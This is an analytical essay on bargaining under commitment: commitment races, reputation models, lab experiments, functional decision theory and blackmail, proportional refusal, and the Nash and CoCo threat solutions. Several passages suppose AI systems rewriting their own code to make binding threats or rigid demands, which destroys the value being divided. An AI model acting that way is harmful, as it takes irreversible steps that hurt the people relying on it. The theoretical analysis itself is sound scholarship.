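Trying to commit gives a higher average payoff in both columns. Against an opponent who is also trying, it raises the average from 5(1 − q) to 5(1 − q²), because the opponent's attempt may fail while one's own succeeds. So both sides try, and both succeed 81 percent of the time. Each averages 0.95 units, when each would have had 5 if neither had owned a device. Unlike Chicken, this game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did.

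If q is exactly 1, committing against an opponent who is sure to commit achieves nothing and still reduces a side's payoff by c. Waiting is then the best response, so two of the three surviving outcomes have a single winner. In the third, each side waits with probability c/5. If c is 0.1, each waits only 2 percent of the time, and both commit in 96 percent of cases.

The damage shrinks as commitments become weaker. At q = 0.1, the two sides collide only 1 percent of the time. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both sides' power to commit approaches zero, outcomes converge to a generalized version of the Nash bargaining solution. Commitments that wear off also do less harm. In the model from Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), both sides begin with incompatible demands and reach agreement once one side's commitment decays. Faster decay leads to more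 equal terms. Neither result gives much reason to expect less harm from a program that can bind itself firmly and permanently.

With more than two bargainers, efficiency can depend on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* analyses players who can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal below a threshold. If agreement must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium in which the players waste some of the gains, but under any majority or supermajority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A likely reason is that any player can block a unanimous deal, while a majority can leave out someone who has committed to an extreme demand.

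### Pretending to be stubborn

A bargainer who can't make a commitment may still gain from looking like someone who has. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) assumes that each side has a small probability of being an obstinate type, who always demands the same share and rejects anything less. Everyone else is rational and impatient, and can imitate the obstinate type for as long as this benefits them.

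If both sides can make offers often, a rational bargainer who departs from its initial demand reveals that it is rational, and then concedes to the other's demand almost at once. In effect, each side can only hold out or give in at any moment. Abreu and Gul derived this structure, called a war of attrition, as the limit of a wide range of bargaining procedures.

How fast must each side give in? Let the total be 1, and let the two sides demand α₁ and α₂, which add up to more than 1. Side 1 can give in now and take 1 − α₂. If it loses value from delay at rate r₁, waiting costs it r₁(1 − α₂) per unit of time. If side 2 gives in first, side 1 gains an extra α₁ + α₂ − 1. Side 1 is indifferent between waiting and giving in when side 2 gives in at the rate

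λ₂ = r₁(1 − α₂) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1).

Suppose each side demands 7 of 10 units and has a 5 percent chance of being obstinate, and the units lose value at a rate of 10 percent a month. Each side then gives in at a rate of 0.1 × 0.3/0.4, or 7.5 percent a month. After about 40 months every rational bargainer has given in, so the two sides fail to agree only if both are obstinate, which happens in 1 case in 400. A rational bargainer averages 3 units, because giving in at the start is as good as anything else it can do, and together the two sides lose more than 4 of their 10 units to delay.

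If the sides differ, the one that would take longer to reach the point where only obstinate types remain must give in at the start with some probability. Patience, a greater chance of being truly obstinate, and a more modest demand all strengthen a bargainer. A very greedy demand therefore weakens even a bargainer who is only pretending to be bound by it.

This delay disappears as obstinate types become very rare on both sides, if there is a wide range of demands to imitate. Each side's share is then inversely proportional to its impatience, so a bargainer who loses 5 percent a month gets twice as much as one who loses 10 percent. Abreu and Gul also cite a model by Compte and Jehiel in which delay persists even in the limit.

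In the model, permanent breakdown is rare because rational bargainers remain free to give in. But in a commitment race, an agent that has rewritten its code to insist on 7 units is actually obstinate, not just pretending to be. If commitment devices make such agents common, then z, the probability that a bargainer is obstinate, is no longer small, and the chance that two obstinate bargainers meet and never agree is z².

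### What people do when they can commit

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer, 2015) tests Abreu and Gul's model in a laboratory experiment that deliberately included some obstinate bargainers. Subjects imitated these bargainers' demands, as the theory predicts.

Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitments that were certain to bind. Their 288 participants at a laboratory in Jena, Germany, bargained in pairs over 12 euros for 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. A proposer suggested a division, and a responder stated the smallest amount they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

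In one version of the experiment, nobody could commit. In another, only the responder could, by fixing a minimum that the proposer saw before making an offer. In the last version, both could commit at the same time, and each then saw what the other had done. A self-interested responder who can commit should insist on 10 euros, since the proposer can't get more than 2 by refusing. The same prediction holds when both can commit, assuming the proposer is at all unsure what the responder will do, because the proposer then does better to stay flexible and adapt the offer to the responder's minimum.

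Responders used their power, but far less than this. Across the two versions with commitment, they committed to an average minimum of about 6.4 euros, significantly more than the minimum they chose when the proposer couldn't see it. The most common commitment was an even split, and nobody committed to 10. In the version without commitment, seven proposers claimed 10 euros or more for themselves a total of 39 times, so people weren't simply too timid to ask for that much. Proposers who could gain nothing by committing often committed anyway, also to an even split.

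Simultaneous commitment also did not produce the expected collisions. Responders made fewer ambitious commitments when the proposer could commit too. By the late rounds, players wasted almost nothing in both versions that allowed commitment, while responders who couldn't commit were still rejecting low offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this pattern.

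These results are encouraging about people, and they also bear on the clash between fairness standards. Because the proposer got 2 euros without a deal, there was a case for splitting only the gains from agreement, which would have given the proposer 7 and the responder 5. If proposers had committed to that standard and responders to an even split of the total, their demands would have added up to 13 euros, more than the 12 available. Instead, both sides moved toward 6 each. But they were students from one university, dividing a small sum with an obvious midpoint, and they had 16 rounds to learn. Two AI systems with different origins might not find the same split obvious, and they might have only one chance to agree.

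Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders set the cost of backing down from their own minimum. Proposers conceded more when backing down was too costly to be worthwhile. But responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew about the proposer's commitment, so the risk of deadlock did not seem to influence them much.

### Can you just refuse to look?

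A driver in Chicken could put on a blindfold. If the other driver knows about the blindfold, they have no reason to tear out their own steering wheel, because the blindfolded driver can't see that it's gone. If both drivers are blindfolded, neither has a reason to tear out their wheel.

In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen and Tan (2007) studied whether people avoid information of this kind. A proposer in the Ultimatum game could learn the responder's minimum acceptable offer for free before making an offer. The responder set the minimum while the proposer was deciding whether to look.

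The responder chooses a minimum at the same moment that the proposer decides whether to look, so looking can't change it. A self-interested proposer should therefore look and offer exactly that amount. But a responder who expects this should set a very high minimum and take most of the money. Proposers as a group would do better if they could never look, but Poulsen and Tan found that the number who looked grew over time. Poulsen (2007), in *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, similarly found, using an evolutionary model, that responders get a larger share when proposers are more likely to learn the minimum and can learn it more cheaply.

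A private resolution not to look at the other side's move isn't enough, because looking is tempting once they have made it. The other side has to know that you won't look and won't be able to later, so not looking requires a commitment of its own. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, Poulsen treats committing not to see something as a strategic move of the same kind as burning one's bridges.

Two blindfolded drivers still have to play Chicken. Each must decide whether to yield without seeing the other, and they can still crash. A driver may also gain an advantage if the other sees the blindfold and expects them to go straight, in which case both drivers will race to put one on first. Similarly, if an AI system declines to simulate its opponent, the opponent may still simulate it. Refusing to look keeps the system from being influenced by what it would have learned, but doesn't stop the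 opponent from committing in the hope that the system will look.

### Flexibility and raw power

Another objection is that committing means giving up the freedom to act on anything learned later. People can break an oath and lose some of their reputation, but an agent that can't go back on its word should think much longer before giving it.

Committing does give up flexibility, but the calculation for Chicken already includes that loss. A driver who waits can still yield after seeing the other car, yet committing is better when the other driver is likely enough to wait. Agents also tend to value flexibility less than would be best for the group, because each bears only part of the damage when commitments conflict. Writing exceptions into a commitment would preserve some flexibility, but the agent would still have to choose them before knowing whom it will meet.

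A more sceptical view is that bargaining skill matters much less than power. If one agent can reduce another's payoff by at most X, it can't extract concessions worth more than X, however early it commits. A weak agent therefore has little to threaten with, and one strong enough to do enormous harm can often take what it wants without bargaining. On this view, threats matter mainly between agents of similar strength, or where destroying things is much easier than making them.

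Those exceptions may be important. In the threat game the threatener can destroy 8 units while losing 1, and on Parfit's island a single bomb gives one person control over an equal. An agent that would gain more from extra power than from extra bargaining skill can still gain something by committing early. Raw power limits how much anyone can win in a race but not how much they can lose, because two sides that carry out their threats against each other may destroy far more than either demanded.

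## How does an updateless agent resist threats and greedy demands?

A threat is profitable only if enough targets give in. In the threat game, a threatener that binds itself needs a better than 1/7 chance of payment, so threatening stops being worthwhile once more than 6/7 of targets refuse. If the threatener knows that a particular target will refuse, it expects to lose 1 unit by making the threat, so it makes none and the target keeps all 10 units.

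An updateless agent chooses between paying and refusing by comparing how it would fare under each policy, including how many threats each would attract. Suppose every threatener it might meet would threaten an agent that pays, and a share r would threaten even an agent that refuses, perhaps because they misjudge it or never consider its policy. An agent that pays then loses 6 units every time, while one that refuses loses 8 units in a share r of cases, or 8r on average. Refusing is the better policy when r is below 3/4.

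The same fraction came up for a causal decision theorist, who pays if the punishment is more than 3/4 likely. Both agents compare a sure loss of 6 with a chance of losing 8. The causal decision theorist considers how likely the punishment is now that the threat has arrived, while the updateless agent considers how likely the threat would have been to arrive at all, given a policy of refusing. The updateless agent can therefore refuse even when it is certain that the punishment will follow.

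More generally, suppose the threatener demands d, would lose c by punishing, and would inflict a loss of h. Threatening stops being profitable when the chance of refusal exceeds d/(d + c), and refusing is the better policy when r, the share of threateners who would make the threat anyway, is below d/h. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. She loses by threatening if more than two-thirds of people like Bob refuse. Refusing is the better policy for Bob only if fewer than 10 percent of people like Alice would threaten him anyway.

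### Refusing without a device

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a harsher case, Mechanical Blackmail, which comes from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1 million if it became public. She has written a program that will publish the information unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly, and runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent then receives a letter about the program.

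Agents that follow CDT or EDT pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer can work this out, so she runs the program. Before she made her prediction, both agents would have paid to bind themselves to refuse.

An agent that follows functional decision theory, or FDT, refuses. It asks what would happen if its decision function, the rule that turns its situation into a choice, had a different output. It picks the output a with the highest value of

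E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)],

where V is the value of the outcome, P is the agent's beliefs, G is a map of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. In CDT, the "do" applies to the act, and the blackmailer's prediction stays fixed. In FDT, it applies to the output of the decision function, and the prediction changes too, because the blackmailer made it by working out what that output would be. If the output is "pay", the agent gets the letter and loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the blackmailer never runs the program.

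This doesn't require the agent to believe it can send signals into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as an updateless agent does, but they say the two versions differ only in some multi-agent problems.

The agent also refuses if the blackmailer is slightly fallible. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09 percent of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. The agent pays if the error rate is above 0.1 percent. The paper gives 0.011 percent as an error rate at which the agent pays, but 0.11 percent would fit its other figures. The table compares the three cases.

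| | Threats stop paying if the chance of refusal is above | Refusing is the better policy if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| Threat game | 86% | 75% |
| Alice's button | 67% | 10% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An updateless agent that reconsiders whether to pay after receiving the letter gets the same answer as before, because it still compares policies by its prior. So it needs no device to stop it from changing its mind. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. Binding oneself takes foresight and may use up resources, and Schelling's target had to do it before the threatener committed. An updateless agent can refuse a threat it had never considered. It would also turn down an offer to follow CDT until the threat was over, since blackmailers would target an agent that accepts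 such offers.

The same reasoning leads the agent to keep promises. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a ride to the city for $1,000, which the agent would have to withdraw from an ATM there. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy, and the agent values its life at $1 million. A causal decision theorist knows that it will have no reason to pay after arriving, so it can't honestly promise to, and the driver almost always leaves it behind. An updateless agent pays, because a policy of paying costs it $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing costs $990,000. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) calls this "costless commitment" and notes that it works better the more accurately the other side can predict the agent.

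### Why others must be able to predict the refusal

A secret policy of refusing gives an agent no protection. Suppose half of all targets refuse and the threatener can't tell which. It gains 6 units when a target pays and loses 1 when a target refuses, so it averages 2.5 units per threat and threatens everyone. Payers end up with 4 units and refusers with 2. If more than 86 percent of targets refused, the threatener would stop, and the remaining payers would benefit without having risked anything.

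Suppose the threatener can judge whether a target will refuse, and is right with probability a. If half of all targets refuse, one that looks like a refuser will still pay with probability 1 − a. The threatener loses only 1 unit when a threat fails, so a threat is worthwhile if the chance of payment is at least 1/7. It will therefore spare the apparent refusers only if a is above 6/7. If 80 percent of targets refuse, it will spare them at any accuracy above 60 percent.

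Whether a policy of refusing protects an agent also depends on how the threatener predicts the agent's response. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor doesn't have to model an agent's reasoning. In his example, Scottish people tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people tend to take two, and the predictor only knows where the agent is from. If a blackmailer chose her victims this way, a policy of refusing wouldn't protect someone from a country where most people give in. She would be part of the share r that threatens him regardless.

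MacAskill objects to FDT on the grounds that most ways of predicting people don't involve running their decision procedure, so FDT would treat most predictions as mere correlations and recommend the same acts as CDT. He also argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. A calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer could be running a different algorithm from an ordinary one, or the same algorithm with different notation. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out which things depend on an agent's decision function, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. An agent that already has an estimate of r can apply the break-even condition for refusing without such a method, but r may be hard to estimate without one.

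### An evolutionary simulation

Topper tested whether agents following FDT would spread through a simulated population. In his first experiment, 10,000 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, 100 times per generation. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. After each generation, 1 percent of agents reproduced and 1 percent died. Agents with higher scores were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Another 0.1 percent changed type at random.

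One-third of the agents always cooperated, one-third always defected (as CDT recommends in a single game), and one-third followed FDT. Before each game, every agent received a signal about its opponent's type that was correct 90 percent of the time. The FDT agents assumed that other FDT agents who received the same signal would make the same choice, so they cooperated with apparent FDT agents and defected against everyone else. In the first generation, this gave them an expected score of 6.8, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators.

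The FDT agents came to dominate the population, and did so again in six runs with random payoffs and in one where defectors began with a large majority. That last result depended on mutation. Without it, the defectors kept a lead of about nine to one. The FDT agents needed a signal about 65 percent accurate. At 60 percent or below, they always defected and did no better than the defectors.

A second experiment used Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the second box only if it expects that the agent would take only that box if it saw both full. This resembles blackmail because the agent's policy affects what situation it faces. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, FDT agents took over the population within 100 generations. When Topper picked the payoffs and the accuracy at random, they quickly took over in three of six runs. In a third game, where agents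 tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, the population settled at about 78 percent FDT and 22 percent CDT.

None of these games involves threats, and the CDT agents couldn't bind themselves or rewrite their own programs. The results therefore show an advantage over agents that always choose acts one at a time, but not over the "son-of-CDT" that a self-modifying CDT agent would become. Topper also assumed that FDT agents know how their decisions are related, though FDT still has no general method for determining this.

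Refusers would probably have a harder time spreading in the threat game, because a small group of them would need to be very easy to recognize. If only 10 percent of targets refuse, the threatener will spare an apparent refuser only if its judgments are more than about 98 percent accurate. At lower accuracy, it threatens everyone, and payers do better than refusers.

### What if the threat has already arrived?

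The decision theorist Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, calls the advice to refuse blackmail "insane" in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that a blackmailer will keep it secret for $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, and you are certain that you will never face a similar situation again. FDT tells you to refuse because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz objects that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since the blackmailer has already made the threat.

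Because of the break-even condition, the two sides disagree in fewer cases than it first appears. If ruin is as bad for you as losing $1 million, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer would threaten fewer than one refuser in a million. If she would threaten one in a thousand, an updateless agent pays the dollar too. But Schwarz can stipulate a blackmailer accurate enough that the two sides do disagree, and he admits that neither can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

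Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusing blackmail on the grounds that agents that refuse end up with more on average. Schwarz replies that this depends on which people are compared. People who pay do better among those already facing blackmail, while people who refuse do better among everyone who might have faced it, because few of them are ever blackmailed. A comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* claims that a trivial expected value calculation shows that winning agents do not give in to blackmail, but this is only true if the calculation starts before the threat.

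Schwarz agrees that the second comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime, but he notes that FDT might still lose in a world where someone punishes agents for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem, not on which theory it follows. They have no precise definition of fairness, which MacAskill considers a serious weakness.

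MacAskill's main example is more extreme than blackmail. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted you would take the right one, and she left a note telling you so. If she had predicted you would take the left box, she would not have put a bomb there. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and you are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

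FDT recommends the left box, even though you can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the best outcome if you know exactly what each act will bring.

The researcher Abram Demski replied that the right standard is expected value according to the prior. Before the prediction, a policy of choosing left saves $100 almost every time and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of killing you. People take far greater risks for much less when they cross a road to buy a coffee. MacAskill doesn't find the prior a compelling standard for someone who already knows the bomb is there. Another commenter pointed out that the example doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If it saw an empty left box, what you would do on seeing a bomb had no influence on the prediction, and an updateless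 agent chooses right.

MacAskill's view of the island case is close to Parfit's. He suggests using CDT to judge dispositions and acts separately, so that refusing blackmail can be the wrong act even if it comes from the right disposition. A designer who knows in advance that others will examine the agent would then build the same agent as under FDT. The disagreement still matters for an agent that never had the chance to adopt the disposition, and for one deciding whether to keep to its policy after a threat.

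Schwarz proposes making an agent resist blackmail by changing what it cares about instead. If the victim has enough pride to prefer being ruined along with the blackmailer to giving in, refusing is his best response even under CDT. In the threat game, his pride would have to be worth more than 2 units, because paying leaves him with 4 and refusing with 2. In Mechanical Blackmail, it would have to be worth more than $999,000. This avoids the philosophical dispute, but a fixed amount of pride doesn't adjust to r. A victim with enough pride would keep refusing even if nine out of ten threateners would threaten him anyway, while an updateless agent would pay.

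### Threats, boulders and hard offers

A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that is rolling toward the car by chance. The boulder would be there whatever the driver's policy was, so r is 1. But if someone pushed the boulder because he expected drivers to swerve and wanted the road to himself, the reasoning about threats applies, because a driver known never to swerve might not have faced the boulder.

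It also applies to an opponent that makes itself behave like a boulder, for example by deleting its ability to respond or by sending a messenger who has no authority to negotiate. The messenger can't change the demand, but the sender could have chosen differently and may have sent the messenger because targets tend to give in. An agent therefore has to ask whether the demand is fixed and also why it is facing such a demand. If it can't tell why, it can estimate how often such a demand would have come regardless of its policy, and use that as r.

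This suggests resisting if you would have been better off had the other side known in advance that you would refuse. That is usually true of threats, but it isn't true of warnings. Parfit's landlord would still let the flat to a higher bidder if he knew the tenant would ignore him, and a bank would still repossess a house from a borrower known to ignore its letters.

Criminal prosecution is harder to classify, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists it among the borderline "legitimate" threats. Imprisoning a thief leaves both the state and the thief worse off, so the threat of prison meets Parfit's definition of a threat. But a state that prosecutes every thief to deter others will also prosecute one who is known to ignore the law. For any individual, r is close to 1, so it is better to comply.

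The test also depends on what the other side would have done instead. Suppose a proposer in the Ultimatum game offers 1 unit out of 10. If he would otherwise have walked away, accepting is the better policy, because a responder known to refuse such offers gets 0 instead of 1. If he would otherwise have offered 5, refusing is better, because the responder gains 4 by being known to refuse.

In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong distinguishes extortion, which is demanding something under threat of harm, from brinksmanship, which is demanding a better deal under threat of destroying the existing one. Either threatener may be willing to suffer a loss to carry out the threat. Armstrong has argued that extortion and offers of trade differ little except in their "default point", the outcome against which gains and losses are measured. For example, an offer of 1 unit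 out of 10 is a gain of 1 for the responder if the default is no deal, but a loss of 4 if the default is an even split.

People's baselines often depend on what they think others owe them. Most people would call it extortion if a man demanded $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond, even though his offer leaves the child better off than if he had never come by. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of putting the public in danger.

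One possible baseline is what each side would do if it weren't trying to influence the other. This works well for the threat game. The threatener has no use for the punishment except to get paid, so the baseline is (0, 10), and an agent can refuse to pay anything without deciding what is fair. In the Ultimatum game, the same baseline is no deal, which gives (0, 0). Both sides can gain from a deal, but this baseline doesn't determine how they should divide the 10 units. To resist a greedy demand, an agent also needs a view about what share is fair.

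### Proportional refusal

Suppose an updateless responder thinks 5 units each is fair, but a proposer demands more than 5 for itself. If the responder always accepts such demands, proposers will demand 9. If it always refuses them, proposers have no reason to demand more than 5, but the responder gets nothing whenever one does so anyway.

Yudkowsky suggested a compromise, proportional refusal, in which the responder accepts an unfair demand just rarely enough that making it doesn't pay. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer averages px. This is less than the 5 it could have had for certain if

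p < 5/x.

So the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/x. The table ignores the small margin needed to make greed strictly unprofitable.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Share of the 10 units lost on average | Proposer averages | Responder averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always | none | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5/6 of the time | 1/6 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 5/7 of the time | 2/7 | 5 | 2.14 |
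| 9 | 5/9 of the time | 4/9 | 5 | 0.56 |

If the responder accepted unfair demands more often than this rule allows, they would become profitable. Suppose it instead accepted with a probability equal to the share it is offered. An even split would still be the proposer's best demand, but the responder would accept 4 units out of 10 only 40 percent of the time instead of 83 percent, and would reject half of all even splits.

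Proportional refusal does better than always refusing when some proposers would make greedy demands whatever the responder's policy. Suppose a share r of proposers always demand 6, and the rest demand 6 if the responder always accepts and 5 otherwise. Always accepting is worth 4 units. Always refusing a demand for 6 is worth 5(1 − r), which is better than always accepting only if r is below 1/5. Proportional refusal is worth 5(1 − r) + 3.33r, which is better than always accepting as long as r is below 3/5.

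The rule doesn't depend on when the proposer made its demand or whether it can still back down. A proposer that binds itself to demanding 6 gets the same 5/6 chance of acceptance as one that just asks for 6. This removes the advantage of committing first against such a responder, at least for proposers that take its policy into account. The proposer must be unable to predict or influence the responder's random choice. A proposer that could foresee the result would demand 6 only when the responder was going to accept.

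A proposer can use the same rule. If it thinks an even split is fair and the responder insists on 6, it can offer 6 with a probability just under 5/6, and otherwise make a lower offer that the responder will reject.

In Chicken, suppose a driver considers mutual yielding fair, which gives each side 3. If the opponent has torn out the steering wheel, the driver can yield with probability p, which gives the opponent an average of 5p − 5(1 − p). This is below 3 when p is below 4/5, so the driver yields just under 80 percent of the time, and the two crash otherwise. The driver averages about −0.2, compared with 1 if it always yielded, so resisting loses more when a breakdown is a disaster rather than just a missed deal.

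Proportional refusal can also greatly reduce an agent's losses from resisting threats. It helps little in the threat game, where a target can give in at most 1/7 of the time before the threat becomes profitable. But in Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer would lose $1 million if the agent refused, so even a small chance of refusal deters her. If the agent refuses once in 500 times, the blackmailer loses about $1,000 on average by blackmailing it. If she does so anyway, the agent loses $2,998 on average instead of the $1 million it would lose by always refusing. This policy is better than always paying if r is below about 1/3, whereas always refusing is better than always paying only if r is below 0.1 percent.

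This also partly weakens Schwarz's objection. If the blackmailer who wants $1 would lose $1,000 by exposing you, you can make her threat unprofitable by refusing just over once in 1,001 times. You would still run a small risk of ruin over a dollar, which Schwarz could call irrational, but you would almost always pay. An agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs can't work out a safe probability of paying, so it may have to refuse every time.

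### When both sides think they are being fair

The responder treats a greedy proposer the same as one that sincerely believes it deserves more than half, because accepting too often would reward the higher demand in either case. As a result, two honest agents with different standards of fairness also lose part of what they could have shared.

For example, the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's story have 10 units of computing time to divide, and the second can use at most 5. The first thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, (6.67, 3.33), is fair, and the second thinks the Nash solution, (5, 5), is. If the first proposes its own solution, the second thinks the first is asking for 6.67 when it deserves 5, so it accepts just under 3/4 of the time. On average, the first gets 5 units, the second gets 2.5, and 2.5 are lost. If the second proposes its own solution instead, the first thinks the second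 is asking for 5 when it deserves 3.33, so it accepts just under 2/3 of the time, and each averages 3.33.

This is much better than the outcome in Kokotajlo's story, where rigid commitments made them lose all 10 units. But the loss is still large for a disagreement in which neither side is trying to exploit the other, and it recurs every time they bargain. Over 100 rounds in which the first system proposes, they would lose about 250 of 1,000 units.

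It might seem sensible for an agent to revise its standard if others keep refusing its proposals. People often do this, and Chlaß and Miettinen's participants had 16 rounds to settle on an even split. In Yudkowsky's fictional version, children who play the game repeatedly learn to agree on what is fair, and they refuse less often.

If an agent lowers its demands after refusals, others may refuse on purpose. Suppose it starts out asking for 5 units and permanently lowers this to 4 after ten refusals. An opponent who expects to meet it 100 times can refuse the first ten offers, giving up 50 units, and then collect an extra unit in each of the other 90 rounds, for a net gain of 40. A policy of learning from refusals can therefore reward stubbornness again, even if the agent would never give in to a single greedy demand.

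Defenders of a fixed standard accept that children should learn from each other, since they may be finding out how much effort tasks take different people. They think an adult bargaining with strangers should probably not revise their standard because of refusals, and certainly not toward an unequal split. The distinction seems to be between evidence about the situation and pressure from the other side. If the first AI system learns that the second can use 8 units and not 5, it has a reason to change its view of what is fair, regardless of how often the second has refused. But the second can lie about its needs, so the first must be able to check.

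A fixed standard wastes little only when the parties already roughly agree. If one side asks for 6 of the 10 units and the other thinks 5 is fair, they lose a sixth of the total, and if the first side asks for 9, they lose almost half. Ten units have an obvious midpoint, but real negotiations may involve many issues that each side values differently. Reasonable standards could then be so far apart that proportional refusal wastes nearly as much as always refusing.

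## Which bargaining solutions take away the reward for threatening?

An agent that uses proportional refusal needs a standard of fairness to tell which demands to resist, and some standards reward threats. Suppose A and B have 5 units each, so the status quo is (5, 5), and A owns a button that would change the payoffs to (4, −6). If A pressed it, A would lose 1 unit and B would lose 11. The two can make binding agreements and transfer units to each other, and a unit is worth the same to both.

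Most bargaining solutions start from a disagreement point and divide the gains from avoiding it. If A can make pressing the button the disagreement point, even though A would rather not press it, B seems to gain a lot from any agreement, and A can claim a share of that gain.

### Nash's variable threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his bargaining solution to cases where the players choose the disagreement point. Each player first names a threat that it must carry out if they fail to agree, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. The players then apply the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their gains over that point. Each player can foresee this, so it picks the threat that leads to the best deal for itself, even if it would hate to carry that threat out.

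When players can transfer payoffs, the product of their gains is largest if they reach the highest possible total and split the gain over the disagreement point evenly. If A would leave the button alone when bargaining fails, the disagreement point is (5, 5), so there is nothing to gain and both keep 5. If A threatens to press it, the disagreement point is (4, −6). Those payoffs total −2, 12 less than the status quo total of 10, so each side gets 6 more than at the disagreement point. The result is (10, 0), with B paying A 5 units and A not pressing the button.

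In general, a threat that would cost A an amount c and B an amount h raises A's payoff by

(h − c)/2.

So a threat benefits the threatener whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the threatener, and each extra unit of damage to the other side gains the threatener half a unit. In the earlier threat game, where punishing takes 1 unit from the threatener and 8 from the target, the threatener gets 3.5 of the target's 10 units. If A's button made B lose 31 units instead of 11, it would be worth 15 units to A, more than B has.

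The model assumes that A has a commitment device to make its threat binding. The result also depends on transfers, because if B couldn't pay A, the status quo would be the best outcome for both and A would gain nothing by threatening.

### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, showed that several solutions economists had proposed since the 1950s, including Nash's, give the same answer for two players who know each other's payoffs and can transfer them. They called it the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. For A it is

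½ max(U_A + U_B) + ½ val(U_A − U_B),

and for B the second term is subtracted. The first term is half the highest total the players can reach together. In the second, "val" is the value of a hypothetical game in which A tries to make its lead over B as large as possible and B tries to make it as small as possible.

| A's action | A gets | B gets | Total | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
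| Press it | 4 | −6 | −2 | 10 |

The highest total is 10. B has no moves in this game, so the lead A can guarantee is also 10. A's CoCo value is therefore 5 + 5 = 10 and B's is 5 − 5 = 0, the same as in Nash's model. The two solutions agree in general because splitting the gains evenly preserves whatever lead a player had at the disagreement point, so each player chooses its threat to maximize its lead. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) credits the mathematician Lloyd Shapley with first describing Nash's solution this way.

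The CoCo value seems reasonable when nobody needs to threaten. Kalai and Kalai give the example of two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. Vendor 1 earns $1 per hot dog and vendor 2 earns $2. If both choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
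| Vendor 1 at the beach | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns $50 and vendor 2 earns $100. They could earn $240 in total if vendor 1 went to the airport. The CoCo value gives vendor 1 $95 and vendor 2 $145, so vendor 2 pays vendor 1 $55 to go there. Each gains $45 over the disagreement point, which is what they would have earned by acting in their own interest.

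Kohlberg and Neyman use the same approach, extended to many players, to measure the temptation to abuse power. In one example, many people can each produce 1 unit if a regulator approves, and otherwise nobody gets anything. The regulator's position is worth about a quarter of the total output. If refusing approval would hurt the regulator half as much as it hurts everyone else, for example because of the risk of prison, this falls to about a sixteenth. Kohlberg and Neyman offer these figures as estimates of how much the position is worth to someone willing to extract bribes, not of how much anyone should agree to pay.

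### The axiom behind the reward

Kalai and Kalai proved that, when the players know each other's payoffs, the CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms:

- The players reach the highest possible total.
- Adding a constant to a player's payoff in every outcome adds the same constant to that player's value.
- A player who gets more than the other in every outcome has a value at least as high as the other's.
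- Adding an action that is equivalent to a random mixture of existing actions changes nothing.
- Giving a player an extra action never lowers that player's value.

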